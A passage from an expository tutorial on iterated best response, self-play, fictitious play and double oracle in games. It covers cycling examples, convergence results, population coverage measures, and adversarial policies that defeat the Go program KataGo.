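The cycle depends only on which reply is best, while the equilibrium also depends on how much better that reply is than the others. Schmid makes this point with a game of two actions, A and B. Player 1 wins 1 if both players choose A, wins 4 if both choose B, and loses 2 otherwise. Each player chooses A half the time in the cycle, but two thirds of the time in equilibrium. Although the value of the game is 0, player 1 can win an average of 1 a round by always playing B against an opponent who plays the cycle's average.

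The average does become useful if the learner trains against it, as in fictitious play, which a later section covers.

### A cycle in a game of perfect information

Chess and other games of perfect information always have a deterministic optimal policy, unlike rock-paper-scissors, but Schmid shows that iterated best response can still fail in them. In one version of the example, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 sees the move and replies. After left, player 2 can choose *a*, which loses 1, or *b*, which draws. After right, *c* loses 1 and *d* draws. Player 2 should plan to play *b* and *d*, so the value of the game is 0.

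Suppose player 1 starts by going left. Player 2's best response must include *b*, but its reply to right makes no difference because player 1 never goes right, so "*b* and *c*" is a best response. Player 1 responds by going right and wins 1. Player 2 then has to switch to *d*, but its reply to left no longer makes a difference, so "*a* and *d*" is a best response. Player 1 goes left again and wins, and the sequence repeats forever. Even if player 2 averages over the two plans, playing each half the time, it still loses half a point per game on average.

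The cycle occurs only if player 2 chooses badly in positions that the current opponent never reaches. A subgame is a position and everything that can follow it, and a strategy is subgame perfect if it is optimal in every subgame, including ones that are never reached. The strategy "*b* and *c*" earns as much as any other against a player who goes left, but it isn't subgame perfect, because *c* is a mistake in the subgame after right.

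Schmid states that the sequence does reach optimal play in games of perfect information if every best response is subgame perfect, meaning here that it is the best reply to the opponent from every position. The best last move doesn't depend on later play, so one round gets all the last moves right. The next round gets the moves just before them right, and so on back to the start of the game, so the training rounds together carry out backward induction.

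A learner that only plays against an opponent who always goes left never finds out that *c* is a mistake. It could find out if the opponent sometimes moved at random. This remedy doesn't carry over to games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, neither player knows the other's move when choosing, so the only subgame is the whole game, and every best response is already subgame perfect.

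### Cycles beyond zero-sum games

A game Lloyd Shapley described in 1964 showed that cycling can be even harder to get rid of when payoffs don't sum to zero. One version of it is rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and a draw pays both players slightly less than 0. Its only equilibrium is again the uniform mixture. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) points out that the six pairs in which the choices differ form a set that no player can profitably leave. Iterated best response goes round these six pairs, as in the table above.

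In a 1993 example by J. S. Jordan, three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If all three start with heads, player 3 switches to tails, then player 2, then player 1. With all three on tails, player 3 switches back to heads, and players 2 and 1 follow in turn. The cycle has six steps, and at each step exactly one player wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, every player tosses a fair coin.

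Cycling isn't necessarily bad for the players in these games. In Shapley's game the cycle avoids draws, so each player wins half the time, compared with a third of the time at the equilibrium. In Jordan's game two of the three players get what they want at every step of the cycle, compared with an average of one and a half when they all toss coins. In a zero-sum game, cycling can't make both players better off, because whatever one wins the other loses.

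Real learners usually move gradually towards a best response instead of jumping straight to it, so it matters whether these cycles persist under gradual learning. There are two standard models of this. In best-response dynamics, each player's mixture moves steadily towards the current best response. In the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of exponential weights, an action gains probability when it earns more than the player's average. A cycle is stable if play that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a cycle is stable under one of these models exactly when it is stable under the other.

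They also give a test that runs in polynomial time:

1. For each strategy, keep a running total of what it would have earned against the opponents' play so far. Under best-response dynamics, each player uses the strategy with the highest total.
2. Between two switches the totals grow at constant rates, so a matrix converts the totals at one switch into the totals at the next.
3. Multiply the matrices for all the switches in the cycle to get one matrix for a full lap.
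4. The cycle is stable if this matrix has a single largest eigenvalue (the factor by which it stretches the totals in one direction) and play that starts in that direction follows the cycle, spending some time at every step. The eigenvalue is then greater than 1.

Shapley's game can be worked out by hand if draws have a payoff of exactly 0. Each step lasts as long as the previous step and the one three steps earlier combined. The steps therefore grow by a factor $\mu$ that satisfies $\mu^3=\mu^2+1$, or about 1.47, and each full cycle of six steps takes almost ten times as long as the one before. This is why the players' average strategies never settle.

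Four-step cycles, such as the one in matching pennies, are a special case. The eigenvalue has absolute value 1, so play neither converges to a particular orbit nor moves away from it, and under best-response dynamics the time average converges to the equilibrium.

Biggar and Papadimitriou show that a cycle attracts replicator learners if, at each point on the cycle, the next step is the only profitable move any player has. Both Shapley's and Jordan's cycles meet this condition. The condition can be used to check a known cycle, but it is still unknown whether there is a fast way to find a stable cycle in a given game.

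The order of the payoffs doesn't always determine what gradual learners do. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game with a set of pure strategy combinations that no player can profitably leave. Alternating best responses stay in the set once they enter it, but learners that start close to it drift away under follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of gradual learning rules that includes exponential weights. Iterated best response can therefore wrongly predict where such learners end up.

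### When the process does settle

The best-known games in which alternating best responses always stop are finite potential games. A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. Every switch that raises a player's payoff therefore raises the potential. A finite game has finitely many combinations of strategies, so the potential can't rise forever, and the sequence stops at a pure equilibrium.

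Garrido-Merchán uses a small example in which both players get 3 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B and 0 otherwise, so the potential is their shared payoff. If player 1 starts with A and player 2 with B, one alternating update reaches an equilibrium, but which one depends on who moves. If player 2 moves, both end up at A with 3 each. If player 1 moves, both end up at B with 1 each, and neither can do better by switching alone.

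The convergence guarantee assumes that the players take turns. If they update simultaneously from the same start, player 1 switches to B as player 2 switches to A, then both switch back. They repeat this forever and always earn 0.

Results about potential games are of little use for adversarial games. A two-player zero-sum game has an exact potential only if its payoff has the form $f(x)-g(y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the players' choices, and then each player's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does.

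Best-response updates converge in games that can be solved by eliminating dominated strategies, some of which are zero-sum. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does strictly better against everything the opponent might do, so it is never a best response. After one round of updates, neither player uses a dominated strategy. After two rounds, neither uses a strategy that becomes dominated once the first set is removed, and so on. If only one strategy per player survives, the sequence ends there, under either schedule and from any starting point.

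One example is the game from the first section, in which two players each name a number from 1 to 3 and the larger number wins. Naming 3 dominates naming 1 and, once 1 is removed, dominates naming 2 as well. Two players who start at 1 may move to 2 first, since 2 and 3 both beat 1, but they reach 3 by the second update and stay there. Self-play here works as people usually imagine it, with each version doing at least as well as the last against every opponent.

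Garrido-Merchán describes another safe class, supermodular games, where one player's higher action makes higher actions more worthwhile for the others. Investment and effort often work like this. If all players start at their lowest action, their best responses can only go up, and they stop at the lowest equilibrium. If all start at their highest, they come down to the highest equilibrium. Every other equilibrium lies between these two, so two short runs show the range of possible equilibria. Other starting points may not converge. The game with A and B above is supermodular, but simultaneous updates from a mixed start alternated forever.

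*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) gives a more general condition. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of actions, some sequence of best responses leads to a pure equilibrium. Without this property, play cannot converge from every start. Rock-paper-scissors with water lacks it because, starting from rock against paper, the only best responses cycle through the same six pairs.

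### How often random games cycle

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study how common cycles are when two players with $n$ strategies each take turns best-responding in games with random payoffs. A random zero-sum game has at most one pure equilibrium, apart from ties that have probability zero, so the expected number of pure equilibria they report, $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$, is also the probability that one exists. They compare this with common-interest games, in which both players receive the same payoff.

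| Strategies per player | Chance that a zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium | Expected number of pure equilibria in a common-interest game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.3 |

When each player has ten strategies, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium, where the sequence of best responses can stop. In common-interest games the sequence always stops, because these are potential games. If the two players' payoffs are drawn independently, the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, and about 37% of large games have none.

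In large random zero-sum games where each player has $n$ strategies, the number of best-response cycles grows like half the natural logarithm of $n$, so a game with a million strategies per player has only about six or seven. The length of the longest cycle grows like the square root of $n$, so a game with a hundred times as many strategies has a longest cycle only about ten times as long.

In games that people play, strong strategies usually beat all the weak ones. Random payoffs lack this structure, so these percentages are a poor guide to how soon a chess or poker agent would start to cycle. They are better evidence that convergence depends on such structure, and that a game without it will almost always produce a cycle.

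Best responses may not find a pure equilibrium even when a game has one. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, calculate that the share of random games that converge goes to zero as the number of players or strategies grows. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, find that when players take turns in a fixed order, the process reaches a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. With a random order, it reaches one in almost all large games that have one. A random order can't help with only two players, because a player who has just responded has nothing to change until the other one moves.

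Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that when both players update at once in large random two-player potential games, they almost always end up alternating between two pairs of actions, usually within a few steps. About ten steps are enough for a 95% chance of reaching this cycle. Each player then keeps switching between its actions in two equilibria, as in the game with A and B. In their simulations with three or more players, the process converged to an equilibrium more reliably as the number of actions grew.

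Cycles of best responses also matter for learners that never play a full best response. Karelas and colleagues describe simulations in which Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer ran several learning rules, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play, on random games ranging from zero-sum to common-interest. The games' best-response cycles predicted whether the rules converged. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) cites the same line of work, which covers six learning rules and has support from experiments with human players.

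## Which strategies the sequence never tries

A sequence of best responses can cycle without settling, and it can also leave strategies untried. In rock-paper-scissors the sequence cycles forever, but it has tried every action after two updates. In the game with A and B from the previous section, two players who start with B stop at once and never try A, which would give them three times the payoff. Averaging over a cycle or changing the order of updates sometimes fixes cycling, but neither can recover a strategy that never came up in training.

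### How to measure coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to list the distinct strategies that training has visited, but trivial variations then count as progress. For example, two chess programs are different pure strategies even if they differ only in a position neither ever reaches.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, compare agents by their results instead. An agent's payoff profile lists its payoff against each opponent, and a mixture's profile is the weighted average of its agents' profiles. The gamescape of a population is the set of profiles of all its mixtures. In rock-paper-scissors, the gamescape of rock alone is a point, that of rock and paper is a line segment, and that of all three is a triangle. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves the triangle unchanged. In a large game nobody can list every opponent,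 so the profiles cover only the agents found so far. This can mislead. For example, if the population contains only rock and paper, paper looks like the better move in general.

Wang, Ma and Wellman recommend evaluating a population by the full-game exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of its strategies. Adding a strategy never raises this number, and it reaches zero exactly when the population contains all the strategies of at least one equilibrium. The measure takes a lot of computation, because checking even one mixture requires computing a best response in the whole game.

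A population can have low exploitability and still have a tiny gamescape. In Schmid's game with water, for example, a population that contains only water is unexploitable, but it wins nothing against an opponent who always plays rock.

### The four-action game

Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that beats each of the other three by 0.25 and draws with itself.

| Player 1 plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors | against the fourth |
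|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players always choose the fourth action. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. A player who uses the other three actions with total probability $q$ loses an average of $0.25q$ a round to an opponent who always plays the fourth, so only $q=0$ guarantees the value.

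Iterated best response plays the fourth action only if it starts there. Against rock, paper or scissors, the fourth action earns 0.25 and the winning action earns 1, so a learner that starts from rock switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. A better learner would only make these wrong choices more reliably.

Now suppose the opponent mixes rock, paper and scissors. The fourth action always earns 0.25, and the other three earn the same as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Against the uniform mixture those three earn zero, so the fourth action is the best response. It remains a best response to every mixture against which none of the other three earns more than 0.25. These mixtures form a triangle around the uniform mixture, with 3/16 of the area of the triangle of all mixtures of rock, paper and scissors.

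The fourth action is the best reply only to opponents who play each of the other three at least one time in twelve. An even draw from the last two versions includes at most two actions, so training against it misses the fourth action too. Double oracle, which trains against an equilibrium over all stored strategies, finds it as soon as the population contains the other three.

The table gives the coverage of several populations, with payoff profiles taken against all four actions.

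| Strategies found | Gamescape | Best mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Point | Always rock | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Line segment | ⅓ rock, ⅔ paper | ⅓ |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Triangle | A third each | ¼ |
| All four | Triangular pyramid | Always the fourth | 0 |
| Fourth only | Point | Always the fourth | 0 |

However long the cycle runs, its coverage stays in the third row, and it never tries the fourth action. That action beats any mixture of rock, paper and scissors by 0.25 a round. The sequence would miss it at any advantage greater than 0 and less than 1. If the advantage were 0.9, even the best mixture of the other three would lose 0.9 a round.

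A strategy can be the best response to a mixture of strategies without being the best response to any single strategy in it. Training against one pure opponent favours the strategy that beats that opponent by the most, so a strategy that does fairly well against every opponent can be passed over each time. Some omissions are harmless, because in a finite two-player game a strategy that is not a best response to any mixture is dominated, and a player loses nothing by never trying it.

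### Skill and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Write $f(v)$ for the average payoff of strategy $v$ against all strategies. Then

$$u(v,w)=\bigl[f(v)-f(w)\bigr]+c(v,w).$$

The term in brackets is the transitive part, where $f$ acts as a skill rating and the strategy with the higher rating wins. The remainder $c$ is the cyclic part, in which every strategy's wins and losses cancel out.

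The four-action game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. With all four actions weighted equally, rock, paper and scissors each have an average payoff of −1/16 and the fourth action has 3/16. The transitive part is the fourth action's lead of 0.25 over the others, and the cyclic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Iterated best response never tries the fourth action, though it is the most skilled strategy, because countering the opponent's current move gains four times as much as the difference in skill.

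If a game has no cyclic part, a learner can train against any fixed opponent, because whatever does better against one opponent does better against all of them. Self-play becomes useful when the chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings but levels off as that difference grows, as in chess's Elo system. Once an agent wins 99% of its games against a fixed opponent, a small gain in rating raises its win rate only about a twenty-fifth as much as it would in an even match, so the learner gets almost no signal. Playing against its own latest version keeps the match even. Each version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones, but this no longer follows once the game has a large enough cyclic part.

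The split depends on which strategies go into the average. If a rock-paper-scissors population is half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, paper has an average payoff of ¼ and looks skilled, although the game hasn't changed.

### Self-play and populations in Colonel Blotto

Balduzzi and colleagues tested several training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game with a strong cyclic part. Each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas, wins an area by placing more coins there, and wins the game by taking more areas. There are 66 ways to divide the coins. A 5-5-0 division beats 4-3-3, which beats 6-2-2, which beats 5-5-0.

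The experiment used 1,000 games and gave every method the same number of calls to the learning algorithm. The methods were self-play against the latest agent, fictitious play, double oracle and the researchers' own "rectified" method, which trains agents against opponents they already beat or draw with. To compare two methods, the researchers had each side play the equilibrium mixture of its own agents against the other's. The rectified method did best over a wide range of training budgets, fictitious play and double oracle were about equal, and self-play came last.

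That comparison included only the final agent from self-play. When the researchers kept every agent it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed both fictitious play and double oracle in Blotto. It had explored this game about as well as the other two methods, and had lost mainly because its earlier agents were discarded. In a second game, Differentiable Lotto, where players position servers to attract customers, self-play still came last with all its agents included, though by a smaller margin, so poor exploration seems to have been part of the problem there.

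Wang, Ma and Wellman show that such comparisons can easily mislead. In one of their examples, fictitious play and double oracle have found exactly the same strategies, but fictitious play seems to progress faster because each method is usually scored on its own mixture. They recommend scoring every population by the same rule. Scoring self-play on its newest agent leaves out the other strategies it found.

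### Agents that know only their training partner

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents depend on the partner they trained with. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produced a pair of agents that had learned together. Then they paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. They call the resulting effect joint-policy correlation and measure it as the share of reward that agents from different runs lose compared with agents trained together.

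The largest losses came in laser tag, where two agents move around a grid, see only part of it, and score by hitting each other with a beam. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them, while pairs that had not scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map the loss was 71.7%. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the increase to agents seeing a smaller part of the larger maps. The losses were only 0.3% in an apple-collecting game and 2.2% in a pathfinding game, probably because neither requires much coordination.

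Training against mixtures of stored policies cut the laser tag losses to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest. The original agents had learned habits that suited one partner and had played with few others. The measure adds up both players' points, so it shows that the agents cope badly with unfamiliar partners, but not how heavily a hostile opponent could beat them.

### Do real games narrow at the top?

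Perhaps these gaps matter mainly for weak players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. In such a game there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many ways to play at a middling level.

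"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist. In Go, each player can encode a number about 1,000 bits long in the order they place stones on their own half of the board. Once both numbers are on the board, the player who loses according to a prearranged table resigns. With a suitable table, at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strategies form a single cycle. Nobody plays Go this way, so the proof concerns the wide middle of the top and doesn't establish that the upper end is narrow.

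The evidence for narrowing comes from experiments on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on tiny boards and StarCraft II. For most of them, the researchers built about 1,000 agents from search programs of different strengths, including some programs that tried to lose, and played the agents against each other. They computed an equilibrium from the results, grouped the strategies it used into a top cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. A larger cluster means more cycling at that level of strength. In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middling levels of strength. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing towards the top, and Kuhn poker showed a similar pattern.

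Training only against the latest version can fail to reach the top even when the top is narrow. In the four-action game, the top cluster contains only the fourth action and the second contains rock, paper and scissors. Iterated best response from rock stays in the second cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member belongs to a higher cluster. In the four-action game, only the fourth action beats rock, paper and scissors. When Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learning in the real games, small populations cycled, but beyond a critical size training reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment.

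*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar shape in human games from two online chess servers, with clusters never much larger than 50 strategies. *JiangJun* (2023) also found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The samples leave some doubt about the highest levels of play. The Go boards were only 3×3 and 4×4. The StarCraft agents came from DeepMind's AlphaStar project, which repeatedly trained new agents to beat older ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped the result. More importantly, neither the search programs nor the human players were trying to find a particular opponent's weaknesses.

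### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by self-play. They then trained a new agent, the adversary, solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move.

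The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group, apparently before KataGo detects the danger. The strategy also works on other superhuman programs without further training of the adversary, and human experts can use it without a computer's help.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, which makes a rock-paper-scissors cycle that includes one of the strongest players in the world. Wang, Gleave and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that play becomes mostly transitive at high skill. It rules out a strict version of the spinning top, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The clusters in the experiments satisfy a weaker condition, that a higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one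 when each side plays its best mixture. Under this condition, a strong individual player can still lose to a weak one.

In the four-action game, the missing strategy is never an exact best response to the latest one, so more thorough best responses would not help. They could help in Go, where a perfect learner training against a frozen KataGo would have found a way to beat it, as the adversary did. KataGo's self-play makes small improvements against an opponent that has the same weaknesses, so it may never have reached the positions where ring-shaped groups matter.

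### What later defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo's developers were already starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions like those in the attack. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. After more training, an adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions. A third won 91% at 512 positions with a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

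The second defence trained attacker and defender in alternation for nine rounds, in effect iterated best response. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The process didn't cycle, since both sides could beat opponents from all earlier rounds, but the final defender still had weaknesses. The final attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 positions. A separate attacker, which had never met the earlier defenders and was trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.

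For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. A retrained adversary still won 78% of its games, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness. They suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because playing against an opponent of the same strength that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration. They didn't train a comparable Go program without self-play, so this remains a hypothesis.

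How much such gaps matter depends on the opponent. KataGo's weakness does it little harm against professionals who play normally, but it matters if an opponent can train against a frozen copy or learn the trick from someone who has. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. That is a player's account, not a controlled test, but it fits the finding that experts can reproduce the attacks.

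Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, while finding new attacks takes much more. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. They suggest that training against a population of opponents might discover new attacks automatically and remove the weaknesses, but they did not test this in Go.

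## Best responses to a mixture of past strategies

In the four-action game, the fourth action was never the best reply to rock, paper or scissors alone, but it was the best reply to an even mixture of the three. A learner can therefore reach more strategies by training against a mixture of its past strategies. Each best response is still usually pure, because the mixture is a fixed opponent. The final strategy is a mixture of all the stored responses.

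### Fictitious play

George Brown published fictitious play in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games. Both players choose any first action and then repeat three steps:

1. Count how often the opponent has played each action so far.
2. Treat those frequencies as a fixed mixed strategy and play a best response to it.
3. Add that response to the counts.

Fictitious play outputs each player's average strategy, the share of rounds in which the player has used each action. It weights all of the opponent's past actions equally, whereas iterated best response uses only the latest one.

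Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the exploitability of the average strategies goes to zero in every two-player zero-sum game, no matter how the players break ties. She used induction on the size of the game. Over a long stretch of play, either every action is a best response at some point, which keeps the actions' total payoffs close together, or some action never is, and the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it.

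The uneven-stakes game, in which rock beating scissors pays 2, is an example. The game is symmetric, so both players can use the same counts. If $R$, $P$ and $S$ are the counts of rock, paper and scissors so far, then rock would have earned a total of $2S-P$ against those plays, paper $R-S$ and scissors $P-2R$. The next play is the action with the highest total, and a tie goes to the action that was not played last.

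| Round | Play | Counts (rock, paper, scissors) | Totals (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, −1 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 1 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 1, −1, 1 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 1, −3 |
| 9 | Paper | 3, 4, 2 | 0, 1, −2 |
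| 10 | Paper | 3, 5, 2 | −1, 1, −1 |
| 11 | Paper | 3, 6, 2 | −2, 1, 0 |
| 12 | Paper | 3, 7, 2 | −3, 1, 1 |

After 12 rounds the average strategy is ¼ rock, 7/12 paper and 1/6 scissors, compared with ¼, ½ and ¼ at equilibrium. The best reply to this average would have earned 1 point over the 12 rounds, so the average is exploitable for 1/12 of a point per round. Iterated best response averages a third of each action, which stays exploitable for ⅓ of a point per round however long the cycle runs.

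The totals after round 12 equal those after round 4, so the plays of rounds 5 to 12 repeat forever. Those eight plays contain rock twice, paper four times and scissors twice, which are the equilibrium proportions. The highest total is always 1, so exploitability after $t$ rounds is $1/t$.

Every play in the table is pure, because in each round the learner faces a fixed mixture and picks an action with the highest total. The average is mixed because the best action changes as the counts change. Each round of paper raises the total for scissors, so after enough rounds of paper the learner switches to scissors. Against a frozen opponent, the learner's plays don't change the totals, so the best action stays the same.

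To play the mixed strategy, a designer has to keep the counts of past plays, or every stored agent, and draw one of the past plays at random before each game. A designer who kept only the response from round 12 would always play paper, which loses to scissors.

If ties instead go to the action just played, the runs of each action keep getting longer. After 101 rounds the counts are 25, 60 and 16, and the average strategy is exploitable for 10/101, ten times as much as under the first rule.

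Fictitious play also finds the action that iterated best response misses in the four-action game. Starting from rock, under the table's tie rule, the plays are rock, paper, paper and scissors. The fourth action then ties with scissors for the highest total, and the players choose it in every later round. But the first four plays stay in the average, so an opponent who always plays the fourth action still wins $1/t$ a round against it.

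### How fast the average improves

If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, Robinson's proof implies that exploitability after $t$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, up to a constant factor. With ten actions each, this bound is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving exploitability might take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$. At that rate, halving exploitability takes only four times as many rounds.

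Ordinary rock-paper-scissors follows Karlin's rate. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works through the play with ties broken in a fixed order. Successive runs of a single action last 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on rounds, and after $9k^2$ rounds the highest total is $2k$. Dividing by the number of rounds gives an exploitability of about 0.022 after 900 rounds and 0.0022 after 90,000.

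*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows the players to break ties differently each time. In its game, both players name a number from 1 to $n$, and player 1 gets 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. If ties are broken in the worst possible way, fictitious play converges at a rate of only $t^{-1/n}$. The proof embeds a slow run of the two-number game in a run of the three-number game, embeds that in a run of the four-number game, and so on.

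That construction depends on a tie-breaking rule chosen to slow the process down. In Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, the rate appeared to be $t^{-1/2}$. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that rate for the same game in 2021, provided each player breaks ties in a fixed order. So the conjecture could still have been true for ordinary tie-breaking rules.

Wang's paper ruled this out with a game of ten actions per player that has no ties after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting totals. The players cycle through one copy for a long stretch, then the second, then the third, and then return to the first. The copies interact so that play in each one cancels progress in the others. After about $36k^3$ rounds the highest total is about $2k^2$, so exploitability is about $1/(18k)$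 and shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, show that the rate can be slower than any fixed power of $t$. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ in which every best response after the first round is unique.

| Rate | Actions per player | Extra rounds to cut exploitability to a tenth |
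|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 | 100 times as many |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 11 | 1,000 times |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 20 | 10,000 times |
| $t^{-1/8}$ | 76 | 100 million times |

Each game contains the previous one unchanged. The new actions end a stretch of play in the old game and then reset its totals, so a longer stretch can begin. The researchers worked out the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant.

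These games were designed to make fictitious play converge slowly, so they don't predict how it will do on poker. But because of them, a designer can't assume Karlin's rate for an unfamiliar game. Nobody has a general description of the games where the rate holds, although proofs exist for some families, including weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors.

Fictitious play is slow partly because of its step size. At step $t$, it moves its running average a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards the latest best response, even if another fraction would reduce exploitability more. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the fraction that reduces exploitability most. In rock-paper-scissors with both players starting at rock, the best first step is ⅔ of the way to paper, which cuts exploitability from 1 to ⅓. Paper and scissors are then tied as best responses.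 If the tie goes to paper, any further step towards it raises exploitability, so the process gets stuck.

Markakis and Santorinaios avoid this by forcing a small minimum step. They prove that exploitability then shrinks as $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the game.

### An average that never settles

The average strategy can keep changing even after its exploitability has become negligible. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and player 2 pays 1 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. Player 2 can instead sit out for a fee of ¼. In equilibrium, player 2 always sits out, and player 1 can show heads with any probability from ¼ to ¾.

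If player 1 has shown heads more than ¾ of the time, player 2's best response is tails. Each time player 2 shows tails, player 1's total for tails rises, so player 1 eventually switches to tails. The share of heads then drops below ¾ and player 2 starts sitting out. While player 2 sits out, heads and tails earn player 1 the same ¼, so tails keeps its lead and player 1 keeps showing it until the share of heads falls below ¼. Then the same happens in reverse. Each swing of the share between ¾ and ¼ takes twice as many rounds as all the play before it.

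Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that, in a class of games, no tie-breaking rule can make a player's average strategy settle at a single point. The result applies when the player's equilibrium strategies all use every action and fill a region of positive size, and the average starts outside that region. The continued movement is harmless in itself, because every strategy in the region is an equilibrium strategy. But it means that a designer should decide when to stop training by measuring exploitability, not by waiting for the average to stop moving.

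### Double oracle

Fictitious play never discards its early mistakes. Double oracle can, because it recalculates the weights on all stored strategies in every iteration.

The method comes from a 2003 paper by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their running example is a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors that make some routes costly. The problem is a matrix game with a row for every deterministic plan, which is usually far too many rows to write out. Once the sensors are in place, however, finding the cheapest path is an ordinary planning problem with fast algorithms. An oracle, in this context, is a routine that returns a best response. The algorithm uses one for each player:

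1. Start with one strategy per player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game formed by the strategies found so far.
3. Find each player's best response, from the whole game, to the other's equilibrium mixture.
4. If neither response improves on the equilibrium, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the population and go back to step 2.

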